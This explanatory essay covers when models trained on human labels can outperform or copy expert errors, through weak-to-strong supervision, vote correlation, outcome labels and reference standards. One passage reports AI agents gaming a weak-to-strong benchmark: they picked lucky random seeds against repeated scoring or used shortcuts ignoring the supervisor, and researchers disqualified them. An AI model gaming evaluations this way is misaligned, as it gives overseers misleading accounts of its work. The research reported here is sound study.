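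**Selection** means giving the answer of whoever knows the subject. It requires people to write more about what they know than about what they don't. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. Each is right on 60% of an equal mix of the two. If both write the same number of answers in each field, a model that copies their full distribution of answers is also right 60% of the time. But if each writes 90% of the answers in their own field, the model is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time.

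In this case the model beats both experts even at a temperature of 1. That doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' proof, which assumed that every expert was equally likely to answer each question. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both in this way only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well each expert does on a question, g is the share of the answers to that question that come from each expert, and E is the average over the test questions. The average is positive if the better-informed expert tends to be the one who writes more.

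In the simulation by Abreu and colleagues, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the models reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects. Even at the loosest setting tested, an expert was only a fifth as likely to state a fact from a subject they knew nothing about as one from a subject they had mastered. Abreu and colleagues present selection as a remedy for misconceptions that many non-experts share. However, the simulated experts' false beliefs appear to have been random and independent, so voting may have contributed to the result.

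Whether real data meets the condition depends on who chooses the cases. People who write online can choose subjects they know, which gives a language model some chance of selecting the better source. A hospital that assigns scans to its radiologists at random removes the connection between a radiologist's expertise and the scans they read.

**Generalisation** means answering questions that no source could answer alone. One expert may know which town a novelist was born in, and another which country that town is in, but neither knows the novelist's country of birth. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on experts' separate facts and on 80,000 examples of such two-step questions in which a single expert knew both parts. They then tested it on questions whose parts came from different experts.

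The model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right kind. Varying the wording of the separate facts raised this to 37%. Writing out the intermediate step, a technique called chain of thought, raised it to over 60%. The model had learned the separate facts almost perfectly, so most of its failures were in combining them. Writing out the town's name helps because each remaining step is then a fact that some expert has stated, which turns the problem back into selection.

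Of these three routes, only generalisation gives correct answers that none of the sources had. But each answer in the experiment followed from two facts in the training data. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme does not cover the discovery of new skills.

### Learning how reliable each labeller is

A simple vote can be worse than the best voter. If one doctor is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and two others are each right on 60%, and all three err independently, their majority is right on 79.2%. Following the first doctor every time would be better. If developers know who gave each label, they can give more weight to the more reliable labellers.

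In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an influential method for estimating how reliable labellers are without knowing the correct answers. It starts with a provisional answer to each case, such as the majority's. It uses those answers to estimate how often each labeller errs, gives the more reliable labellers more weight, and works out new answers. It repeats these steps until the answers settle. The method usually assumes that, among cases with the same true answer, labellers err independently. If several make the same mistake, their agreement makes them look more reliable than they are.

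Guan and colleagues developed a different approach for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade on a five-point scale from photographs of the retina. Their labels were very noisy. Two doctors gave an image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who regraded an image repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time. Only a few doctors had graded most of the 126,522 training images.

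Guan and colleagues trained a network to predict doctors' grades separately, rather than the usual average of the grades for each image. Thirty of the network's 31 sets of outputs each predicted one doctor's grades, and the last predicted those of all the doctors who had graded fewer than 1,000 images. For a new image, the network could then average the 31 predictions.

The researchers also learned how much weight to give each doctor's predicted opinion. For each training image, they took a weighted average of the predictions for doctors who had not graded it, and adjusted the weights to bring that average closer to the grades from doctors who had. Doctors get more weight if their predicted opinions help to predict their colleagues' grades. They can also get more weight if their errors differ from everyone else's, because this makes the average more accurate.

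For the test, three retina specialists graded 3,547 images and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

| How the network used the doctors' grades | Error on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Predict the average grade | 23.83% |
| Predict the average grade, after re-estimating labels by a descendant of Dawid and Skene's method | 23.74% |
| Predict each doctor separately, then average equally | 21.86% |
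| Predict each doctor separately, then average with learned weights | 20.58% |

Predicting each doctor's judgements separately produced most of the improvement, and weighting the doctors added a further 1.28 points. Letting the weights vary from image to image did not help. Guan and colleagues compared networks with each other, so their study shows that keeping track of which doctor gave which judgement makes a model more accurate, but not that the network was better than the doctors.

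The improvement looked smaller when measured against ordinary doctors' grades than against the specialists' consensus. On a separate set of images graded by ordinary doctors, the same change in method reduced the error only from 9.71% to 9.35%. The two sets differ in their sources and in how common the disease is, so the comparison is not exact, but the ordinary doctors' grades may have hidden part of the improvement.

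### Learning from a weaker supervisor

So far, everything the model learned about the answers came from the people who labelled or wrote its data. But modern models are usually pretrained, meaning they learn to predict huge amounts of text before developers train them for a task. Labels for the task may then mainly show the model which of its existing abilities to use.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new cases, and trained a much larger pretrained model, called the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They then calculated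 how much of the gap between the supervisor and this ceiling the student had closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right on 60% of cases, the student on 75% and the ceiling model on 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would also be right on 60% of cases and recover none of the gap.

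Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination the researchers tried, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size. In predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

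The supervisor's errors came from its limited ability, so they were not random like the false digit labels. A student that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce every error. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they did copy some errors. If a supervisor is right on 70% of cases and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share its mistake on at least 10%. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

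When the gap between supervisor and student was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the supervisor's errors. On language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding that peak required correct answers, which a developer would not have in the situation being studied.

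Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. In its simplest form, the student learns from a blend of the supervisor's label and its own current answer. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student currently answers yes, and the two are weighted equally, the new target is 0.65. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the added term raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. However, it also reinforces the student's confident mistakes, and it did not help in every setting.

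The research group EleutherAI has since replicated the result with openly available models. It trained a model with 8 billion parameters on labels from one with 0.5 billion, and the student beat the supervisor on all 21 language datasets where there was room to improve. Most attempts to enlarge the effect failed. The confidence term helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, which is weak evidence of a benefit. Burns and colleagues had also found it less useful for smaller models.

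As Burns and colleagues acknowledge, these experiments have a serious limitation as evidence on whether a model can exceed human experts. The large model's pretraining data included text by people who were much better at the tasks than its small supervisor. The large model therefore surpassed its supervisor partly by drawing on what those people had written. A model that learns from the best human experts may have no better source to draw on.

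### Which errors reach the student?

Theoretical work since then has tried to explain which of the supervisor's errors the student takes over. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, summarise one main answer: a student inherits the errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. For a simple class of linear students, with accuracy measured by mean squared error, they write this as

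supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A

where A is the error the student would make even if it learned from correct labels. The student beats its supervisor if the filtered part is larger than A. This is much the same trade-off as with a formula copied from an expert.

So the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best teacher. Suppose A is 1. A supervisor with an error of 5, of which the student filters out 4, produces a student with an error of 2. A supervisor with an error of 3, all of which the student can represent, produces a student with an error of 4. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled cases cannot, in general, show which supervisor to prefer. Choosing between supervisors requires some correct answers or firm knowledge of how the supervisors were trained. These results do not directly cover large language models, whose training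 is not linear, but early experiments by Burns and colleagues found a similar pattern, with students improving more on their supervisors when the supervisors' errors were harder to imitate.

The number of labels also affects whether a student outperforms its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses simplified models in which the student has more features to work with than its teacher. In some conditions, the student improves on the teacher only if the number of labels falls within a certain range, so adding more can remove the benefit. In others, more labels keep helping once the student is large enough. By contrast, more data could make up for random errors in the digit labels.

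Newer methods try to remove the supervisor's errors before the student learns them. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of correct answers to train a second network that predicts, from the supervisor's internal activity, whether each of its labels is right. The student learns only from the labels predicted to be right, and can then supervise a larger student.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task of judging chatbot replies, and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a total of 800 hours and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics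 but made the student worse at coding.

The 0.97 figure probably overstates what a developer without correct answers could achieve. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered each time, so correct answers guided the choice of method even though the student never trained on them. Some agents exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping whichever happened to score best. Others found shortcuts that ignored the supervisor. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

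Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method, which extends the idea behind Dawid and Skene's, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each kind of case. It then combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's initial judgement, giving the label less weight where the supervisor is unreliable. The method had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the original task, but it improved Claude Sonnet 4's score by half a point, which could have been due to chance. The researchers think the way they asked for the model's initial judgements produced preferences too weak to correct the labels.

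## Which human errors does a model copy, and can outcome data remove them?

A model that always gives its most probable answer avoids mistakes that only a minority of experts make on similar cases. If most experts make the same mistake, the model repeats it and omits the correct answers that the other experts gave.

Suppose a large group of experts reads 1,000 scans and answers yes or no. They are all right on the same 700. On each of the other 300, a misleading shadow leads two thirds of the experts to the wrong answer. The experts who are misled vary from scan to scan, so that each expert is right on 100 of these hard scans. Each expert is therefore right on 800 scans in total, or 80%. A model that learns how often experts give each answer, and always gives the more common one, is right on the 700 easy scans and wrong on all 300 hard ones, so its accuracy is 70%.

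If the model instead drew its answers at random from the probabilities it had learned, it would score 80%, like the experts. Lowering the temperature helped the chess networks trained on weak players, but here it reduces accuracy by ten percentage points. Taking a majority vote among experts also reduces accuracy. A majority of three randomly chosen experts is right on 77.8% of the scans, a majority of five on 76.3%, and the figure approaches 70% as the panel grows.

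Anyone who measured only agreement would get the wrong impression of this model:

| | Accuracy | Agreement with a typical expert |
|---|---|---|
| Typical expert | 80% | 87% |
| Model that gives the majority answer | 70% | 90% |
| Flawless model | 100% | 80% |

The flawless model agrees with the experts least often, while the majority model, the least accurate of the three, agrees with them more often than they agree with each other.

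A majority vote improves accuracy only when the minority it overrules is wrong. In this example, every expert is right on the easy scans, so voting can't help there, and on the hard scans it overrules the third of the experts who are right. If each expert were right on only 80% of the easy scans, with their mistakes scattered across different scans, the typical expert would score 66% overall and the majority model would still score 70%. The model would then be more accurate than the experts while repeating their shared error on every hard scan.

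### How correlation limits a vote

The 300 hard scans are an extreme case of correlated errors. Two experts' errors are correlated if one is more likely to be wrong on a case that the other gets wrong. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same cases.

To see how correlation weakens a vote, count each expert's answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and call the variance of one such answer σ². For *n* independent experts, the share who are right varies from case to case with a variance of σ²/*n*, so a large panel's share hardly varies at all. If every pair of experts has correlation ρ, the sum of their answers contains *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives

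variance of the share who are right = (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

A panel of independent experts would have this variance if its size were

effective number of experts = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between experts (ρ) is 0.1, ten experts are equivalent to about 5.3 independent ones, 100 to 9.2, and 1,000 to 9.9. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 10 here. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives this limit. It also shows, more importantly for accuracy, that the error rate of a very large panel on yes-or-no questions approaches the share of cases on which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right.

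The two results can lead to different conclusions. In the example above, ρ is about 0.58, so even an unlimited number of experts is equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, and a very large panel is wrong on 30% of the scans. If 40% of the experts were misled by the shadow, instead of two thirds, the correlation would still be about 0.32, and the panel would be equivalent to at most about three independent experts. Yet a large enough panel would be right on every scan, because most of its members would be. Correlation slows the benefit of adding experts, but it keeps a large panel's error rate above zero only if there are cases on which most experts are wrong.

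Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly errors correlate between language models. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks with known answers, such as deciding whether a program is correct or whether evidence supports a claim. They treated each vote as the result of a hidden score that falls above or below a cut-off, and estimated the correlation between these scores. The correlation averaged about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. Between repeated answers from the same model, the median was 1.00, and a vote among three such answers was hardly better than a single answer.

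These correlations can't go straight into the formula above, because hidden scores generally correlate more strongly than right and wrong answers do. Li and Hai give a separate formula for the error that remains in a majority vote however many voters join it:

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

Here *p* is the accuracy of one voter, ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, adding voters lowers the error of the majority vote from 20% to about 14%, where it levels off. In this model, a majority vote with very many voters beats a single voter as long as each voter is right more than half the time. The 300 hard scans are an exception because the errors all fall on cases that most experts get wrong.

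In a recent legal test, a majority vote of 15 language models beat most of the models but not the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, and the majority vote was right on 84.3%. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a vote of 15 models with these accuracies would have been right almost every time.

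Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, and the vote did better than 11 of the 15, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained from it. They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But the 98.4% is almost no evidence of what the models know, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

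### Which errors can training remove?

*Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (2023) tested how different labelling errors affect a network that reads chest X-rays. The researchers took 1,000 X-rays of children, half of them with pneumonia, and deliberately mislabelled between 5% and 25%. In some versions they marked healthy children as ill, in others ill children as healthy, and in others they did both. This imitated a common way of building a dataset, in which several radiologists each label a share of the images and nobody checks their work.

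They then trained two versions of the same network. The ordinary version learned only to match the labels. Training also penalised the second version for giving different answers to two randomly flipped copies of each image. Such penalties make it harder for a network to memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones.

On 624 test images with the original labels, the ordinary network's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.79 depending on the errors, and the penalised network's from 0.75 to 0.84. The ordinary network's AUC fell by 0.004 to 0.005 for each additional 1% of wrong labels, whatever the type of error. With the penalty, the fall was close to zero for missed pneumonia and for mixed errors, and about 0.004 for false alarms. The experiment was too small to show that false alarms harmed the penalised network more than the other errors did.

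The researchers call the one-directional errors systematic, but only their direction was systematic. Images received wrong labels at random, as the handwritten digits did, so the errors didn't cluster on faint or difficult images the way a radiologist's would. The researchers didn't test an error that all readers share, and they describe correcting one as "near impossible".

The experiment is also weak evidence that a network can beat its readers. A reader who mislabels 5% of both the healthy and the ill children has an AUC of 0.95, well above the network's best score, so the network could have beaten only much less accurate readers. The researchers also used correctly labelled images to set the strength of the penalty, and a developer with only the readers' labels would not have those images.

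### What can a model learn from outcomes?

If most experts make the same mistake on all similar cases, the correct answer has to come from a source other than their labels, such as outcome labels, which record what later happened or what a decisive test found. A model trained on outcomes can pick up signals that experts overlook, because its training doesn't penalise it for disagreeing with them.

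A 2021 study of knee X-rays shows how much this can matter. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. The grade is only loosely related to pain. Many patients with mild grades have severe pain, and others with visible damage have little. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the grade misses.

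The researchers trained a network to predict each patient's own pain score from an X-ray, without using the radiologists' grades. The 4,172 patients had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 of these patients and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from the other 1,295. They then measured how much of the difference in pain between Black and other patients remained when they compared knees of equal severity.

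| Measure of severity | Remaining difference in pain score | Share of the difference explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network's predictions also accounted for more of the differences by income (32% against 16%) and education (30% against 8%).

The network's predictions were also more accurate than the grade within each racial group, where recognising race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients would not help. The improvement remained when the researchers sorted the predictions into five bins of the same sizes as the five grades, so it did not come only from using a finer scale.

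The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial difference as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on diverse sets of the same size.

These results show that X-rays contain information about pain that the radiologists' grade leaves out. The grade and the other features that radiologists commonly record account for only 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. Learning the rest would not have helped a network trained to reproduce the grades. The results don't show that the network diagnoses arthritis better than radiologists do, because the radiologists were grading visible damage, not predicting pain. Pain depends on much besides the knee, and both measures predict it poorly. The network's score accounts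 for 16% of the variation in pain between knees, and the grade accounts for 10%.

The researchers could not tell which features of the knee the network was using. They estimated that if doctors used its score instead of the grade to judge severity, the share of Black patients' knees that qualify for replacement surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody knows whether the newly eligible patients would benefit from surgery, because no one has yet used the score to choose patients and followed what happened to them.

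Outcomes can also reveal errors in experts' decisions. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied how doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack. They trained a model to predict each patient's risk and looked for patients whom doctors had treated differently than the prediction would suggest.

Such a difference doesn't prove that the doctor was wrong. A doctor who tests someone with a low predicted risk may have noticed that the patient looked grey and was sweating, which the records might not mention. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used health outcomes to check whether doctors were making mistakes or knew something the model didn't. If doctors had good reasons to test these low-risk patients, the tests should find heart attacks more often than the model predicts. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested many patients who were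 predictably at low risk and did not benefit, and did not test others who were predictably at high risk.

Neither a financial incentive to order tests nor pressure to save money easily explains why doctors test both too much and too little. Mullainathan and Obermeyer think that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to signs that seem typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. Their evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. If they are right, a model trained on doctors' testing decisions would also learn to overweight chest pain, just as a formula copied from an expert's judgements keeps the expert's errors in weighting cues.

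### When outcomes are missing

The heart study also has test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. Many outcome labels are limited in this way because human decisions determine which outcomes are observed, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) expresses it as a difference between two probabilities. Developers want P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome given what the records contain, but a model trained only on observed outcomes learns P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability among cases in which someone decided to act.

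Suppose 100 patients have identical records. Doctors test the 40 who look unwell and find 12 heart attacks, a rate of 30%. Among the 60 they don't test, 3 are having a heart attack, a rate of 5%. The true rate for patients with these records is 15%, but a model trained on the test results would predict 30% for all of them. The doctors would then appear to have wrongly left 60 high-risk patients untested, even though they had judged well.

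Statisticians often deal with missing outcomes by weighting the ones they have. If doctors test a quarter of the patients with a certain kind of record, each tested patient of that kind counts four times. This works only if the records contain everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, and every kind of patient has some chance of a test. The second condition, called the positivity assumption, is needed because if doctors never test a certain kind of patient, there are no results to weight. In the example with 40 tested patients, the doctors relied on how patients looked, which isn't in the records, so weighting would still give a rate of 30%.

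Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared hospital shifts with higher and lower testing rates. If doctors are right to leave certain high-risk patients untested, similar patients who happen to arrive during a shift with a higher testing rate should do no better. Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that this comparison confirmed their findings. The comparison assumes that the shifts receive similar patients and don't differ in other ways that affect health, such as how well staff treat the patients they test.

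Bail decisions raise the same problem. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only released defendants can miss their court date or commit another crime. If judges detain the people who seem most dangerous in the courtroom, a model trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk of detained defendants with similar records. In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others.

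Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, 18 of whom miss their court date, and strict judges release 80 of every 100, 14 of whom miss it. A model then picks ten of the 90 defendants released by the lenient judges who would be detained instead. If seven of those ten missed their court date, 11 of the remaining 80 did. The model's choices would then lead to fewer missed dates than the strict judges' choices, 11 rather than 14, with the same number of people in jail. This comparison doesn't require guessing what a detained defendant would have done, because all 90 were released.

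This comparison assumes that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, which is reasonable if courts assign cases roughly at random. It can test a model that detains more people than the lenient judges do, but not one that releases people whom every judge would detain. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges could reduce crime without jailing more people if they followed the algorithm's ranking. As De-Arteaga and colleagues note, methods like this one use disagreement between experts to check a model. They can't help with the kinds of case where every expert makes the same decision and that decision leaves no outcome to observe.

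### When the outcome is not quite the goal

Even a complete record of outcomes may not measure what experts are trying to achieve. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this mismatch the construct gap. They cite a model that predicted patients' future healthcare costs to decide who needed extra care. In the United States, Black patients often have considerably lower healthcare costs than white patients with similar needs, so a model that predicts costs accurately can put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

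The main example is a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives about 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate, with help from a model that predicts whether an investigation would end with the child being placed outside the home. The county chose this outcome because it is serious and depends less on one official's opinion than other outcomes do. But the workers want to know whether a child is at risk, and many children at risk can be helped without leaving their families. A model trained on placements counts those children as if they had not been at risk.

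Experts' actions can also change the outcome. If a social worker's visit makes a child safer, the record contains no harm, and a model may learn that similar cases are low-risk. If hospital staff rush a patient to treatment and the patient recovers, the data may look as if the patient never needed to be rushed. Outcome labels can therefore be biased too, and more data of the same kind will not remove that bias.

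De-Arteaga and colleagues propose training the model on both kinds of label, using the experts' decisions where they are consistent and outcomes everywhere else. Only one worker handles each call, so the researchers can't check whether several workers agree. Instead, they train a first model to predict the workers' decisions and pick out the cases where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95% and its probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that workers do decide that way at least 95% of the time.

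This could still reflect one person's habits. If the same worker takes nearly all the calls on Sunday nights, the first model may be sure about those calls only because that worker is predictable. So the researchers also estimate how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. They drop a case if its prediction depends heavily on only a few people. A final model then learns from these labels:

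- the expert's decision, if experts are consistent on cases of that kind
- the observed outcome, if they are not

The method can also fill some of the gaps that selective labels leave. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, a model has no test results to learn from, but it can learn from the doctors' consistent decision not to test.

All this assumes that consistent experts are usually right. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that if the experts' decisions on the consistent cases match the real goal at least as often as the outcomes do, then the combined labels are at least as close to that goal as the outcomes alone. They acknowledge that the data cannot confirm this condition, because experts can also be consistent when they share a false belief.

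To see what happens when the assumption fails, the researchers ran simulations based on the vital signs of real emergency patients. In the simulations, patients needed priority if they would later be admitted to hospital, were in severe pain or were over 65. The outcome label recorded only admission, so it missed patients who needed priority only because of pain or age. Twenty simulated experts made different kinds of error in judging the patients, and the researchers measured how well each model identified those who needed priority. The figures are AUCs.

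| Error built into the simulated experts | Trained on outcomes only | Trained on experts only | Trained on combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All turn away 72% of the younger, pain-free patients who need admission | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.860 |
| Half turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

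In the first row, the experts are so wrong about one group of patients that a model trained on their decisions does worse than chance. The combined labels still give the best result, because the experts are reliable about older patients and those in pain, whom the outcome label misses. The researchers built that reliability into the simulated experts, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about real hospitals.

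The other rows show which shared errors the model copies. When every expert turns away 80% of the women who need priority, the decisions are too inconsistent to pass the 95% test, so the model learns from outcomes instead. If the experts turn away every woman, their decisions are perfectly consistent, and the model copies them and does far worse than one that ignores the experts.

The same rule would work well on the 1,000 scans at the start of this section, if their outcomes were known and a model could distinguish the hard scans from the easy ones. It would accept the experts' answer on the 700 scans where they all agree and use the outcomes on the 300 where they split two to one, which would avoid the shared error. But the rule cannot catch errors that nearly all experts share. If the shadow had misled 96% of the experts, the rule would have accepted their answer.

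In real hotline calls, De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that workers consistently treated as high risk but that a model trained on placements did not. They report that the combined labels made the model significantly more precise on such cases. They also suggest checking for shared bias by comparing how often the model selects people from different groups with and without the experts' labels, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In the simulation where every expert turned away every woman, adding the experts' labels shifted the difference between women's and men's selection rates by 59 percentage points. The shift was 10 to 21 points in the simulations where bias was less consistent or less widely shared. A large shift is only a warning, because the experts' labels may be correcting a bias in the outcome label. If the outcome label were healthcare costs, for example, good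 expert labels ought to change how many Black patients the model selects, and only someone who knows the field could tell that correction from a new bias.

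## Whose answer should count as correct?

Anyone who tests a model against experts must choose a source of correct answers, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose 100 scans each contain a tumour, and three radiologists read them separately. All three see the tumour on 60 scans, two see it on 21, one sees it on 12, and nobody sees it on the other 7. Each radiologist finds 78 tumours. When they discuss the 12 scans on which only one of them saw the tumour, the other two accept it once they know where to look. A flawless model flags all 100 scans.

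| Source of the correct answer | Tumours in the answer key | Errors counted against the flawless model | Errors counted against a typical radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 78 | 22 | 0, for that radiologist |
| Majority vote of the three | 81 | 19 | 11 |
| The three after discussion | 93 | 7 | 15 |
| Biopsy of every patient | 100 | 0 | 22 |

If the radiologists' majority vote counts as correct, the flawless model scores worse than a typical radiologist. The vote marks 19 of the model's correct detections as false alarms because at most one radiologist saw those tumours, while the typical radiologist is marked as having seven misses and four false alarms. The model scores better than the radiologist if the answers are settled by discussion, but its full lead is visible only when they come from biopsies.

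If one expert's answers are the answer key, no model can outscore that expert. If the key comes from a vote or a panel, a model can outscore the individual members but not the group's final answer. It can also score well by repeating the group's errors. The model in the previous section that always gave the majority answer would score 100% against a majority vote, although it was right on only 70% of the scans. Only a decisive test or later events can show that a model is right where every expert is wrong.

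### Decisive tests and later events

Few studies have a biopsy for every patient, because doctors rarely take tissue from a breast that looks healthy. *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* used tissue samples where they were available and otherwise counted a breast as healthy after at least two years of follow-up without signs of cancer. If the model flags a slow-growing tumour that doctors don't find during follow-up, the flag counts as a false alarm. Longer follow-up would catch more of these tumours, but also some that did not exist when the image was taken.

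A more revealing scan can sometimes supply the correct answer instead of a biopsy. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* compares the system's readings of chest X-rays with CT scans, which can reveal abnormalities that overlapping tissue hides on a flat X-ray. Radiologists also marked whether each abnormality on the CT scan was visible on the matching X-ray, so that missing something the X-ray doesn't show need not count as an error. But because radiologists decide what counts as visible, if investigators exclude the "invisible" abnormalities, they also discard the cases that could show a model detecting something radiologists cannot see.

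For many medical complaints, no single test covers all the possible causes. *Symptom checkers*, a review of how researchers evaluate apps that suggest what a patient may have, describes a delayed standard for such cases, in which a panel of doctors settles the diagnosis after follow-up, when it knows how the illness developed. The panel still relies on judgement, but it has information that nobody had at the start.

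*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) points out that most conditions have no single error-free test. Researchers therefore often have to use experts to judge other experts.

### What discussion adds to a vote

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much a panel's answers change when its members discuss them. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, then reviewed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Three ophthalmologists outside the panel and a model graded the same photographs. The table compares their grades with the specialists' consensus on whether an eye had moderate or worse disease.

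| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Individual specialists, before discussion | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority vote of the specialists, before discussion | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Individual ophthalmologists | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority vote of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Model | 97.1% | 92.3% |

After discussion, the specialists agreed that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote had missed 25 of these, grading 22 as showing no disease. Across all grades, discussion raised the majority grade on 97 photographs and lowered it on 16.

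The model missed 6 of the 210 cases but raised 123 false alarms, compared with 10 for the specialists' vote. The researchers had set it to miss few cases, as a screening programme would want. Over the whole five-point scale, it agreed with the consensus about as well as individual specialists and ophthalmologists did, and Krause and colleagues concluded that it was on a par with them. The specialists, unlike the ophthalmologists, had an advantage in this comparison because their own first grades helped to determine the consensus.

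The choice of standard also affected how much the model seemed to improve during development. The earliest sign of retinopathy is a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that can be smaller than one pixel in a low-resolution image. Sharper images raised the model's AUC for detecting mild or worse disease by less than 1% when measured against the specialists' vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus. The specialists' vote was "no disease" for 58 of the 125 eyes that the consensus graded as mild, so a model that learned to detect these faint signs would have scored worse against the vote.

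Some of that improvement may come from learning the panel's conventions. The researchers chose the model's settings, including the resolution, using other photographs with consensus grades. During their discussions, the specialists also agreed on more precise definitions than the official ones. A specialist later reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the consensus. In 69, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, an oversight that a colleague can point out. In another 30, the two groups disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage, and nobody had evidence beyond the photograph to settle it. That distinction can decide whether an eye counts as mild or moderate.

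Discussion also can't correct a mistake that all three specialists made, because they discussed only the photographs they disagreed on. And some conditions don't show up reliably in a flat photograph. One is macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, which doctors generally need stereoscopic images or another kind of scan to diagnose. The panel looked for fatty deposits near the centre instead. If an eye had swelling but no deposits, the panel would label it healthy, and a model that detected the swelling would be marked as raising a false alarm.

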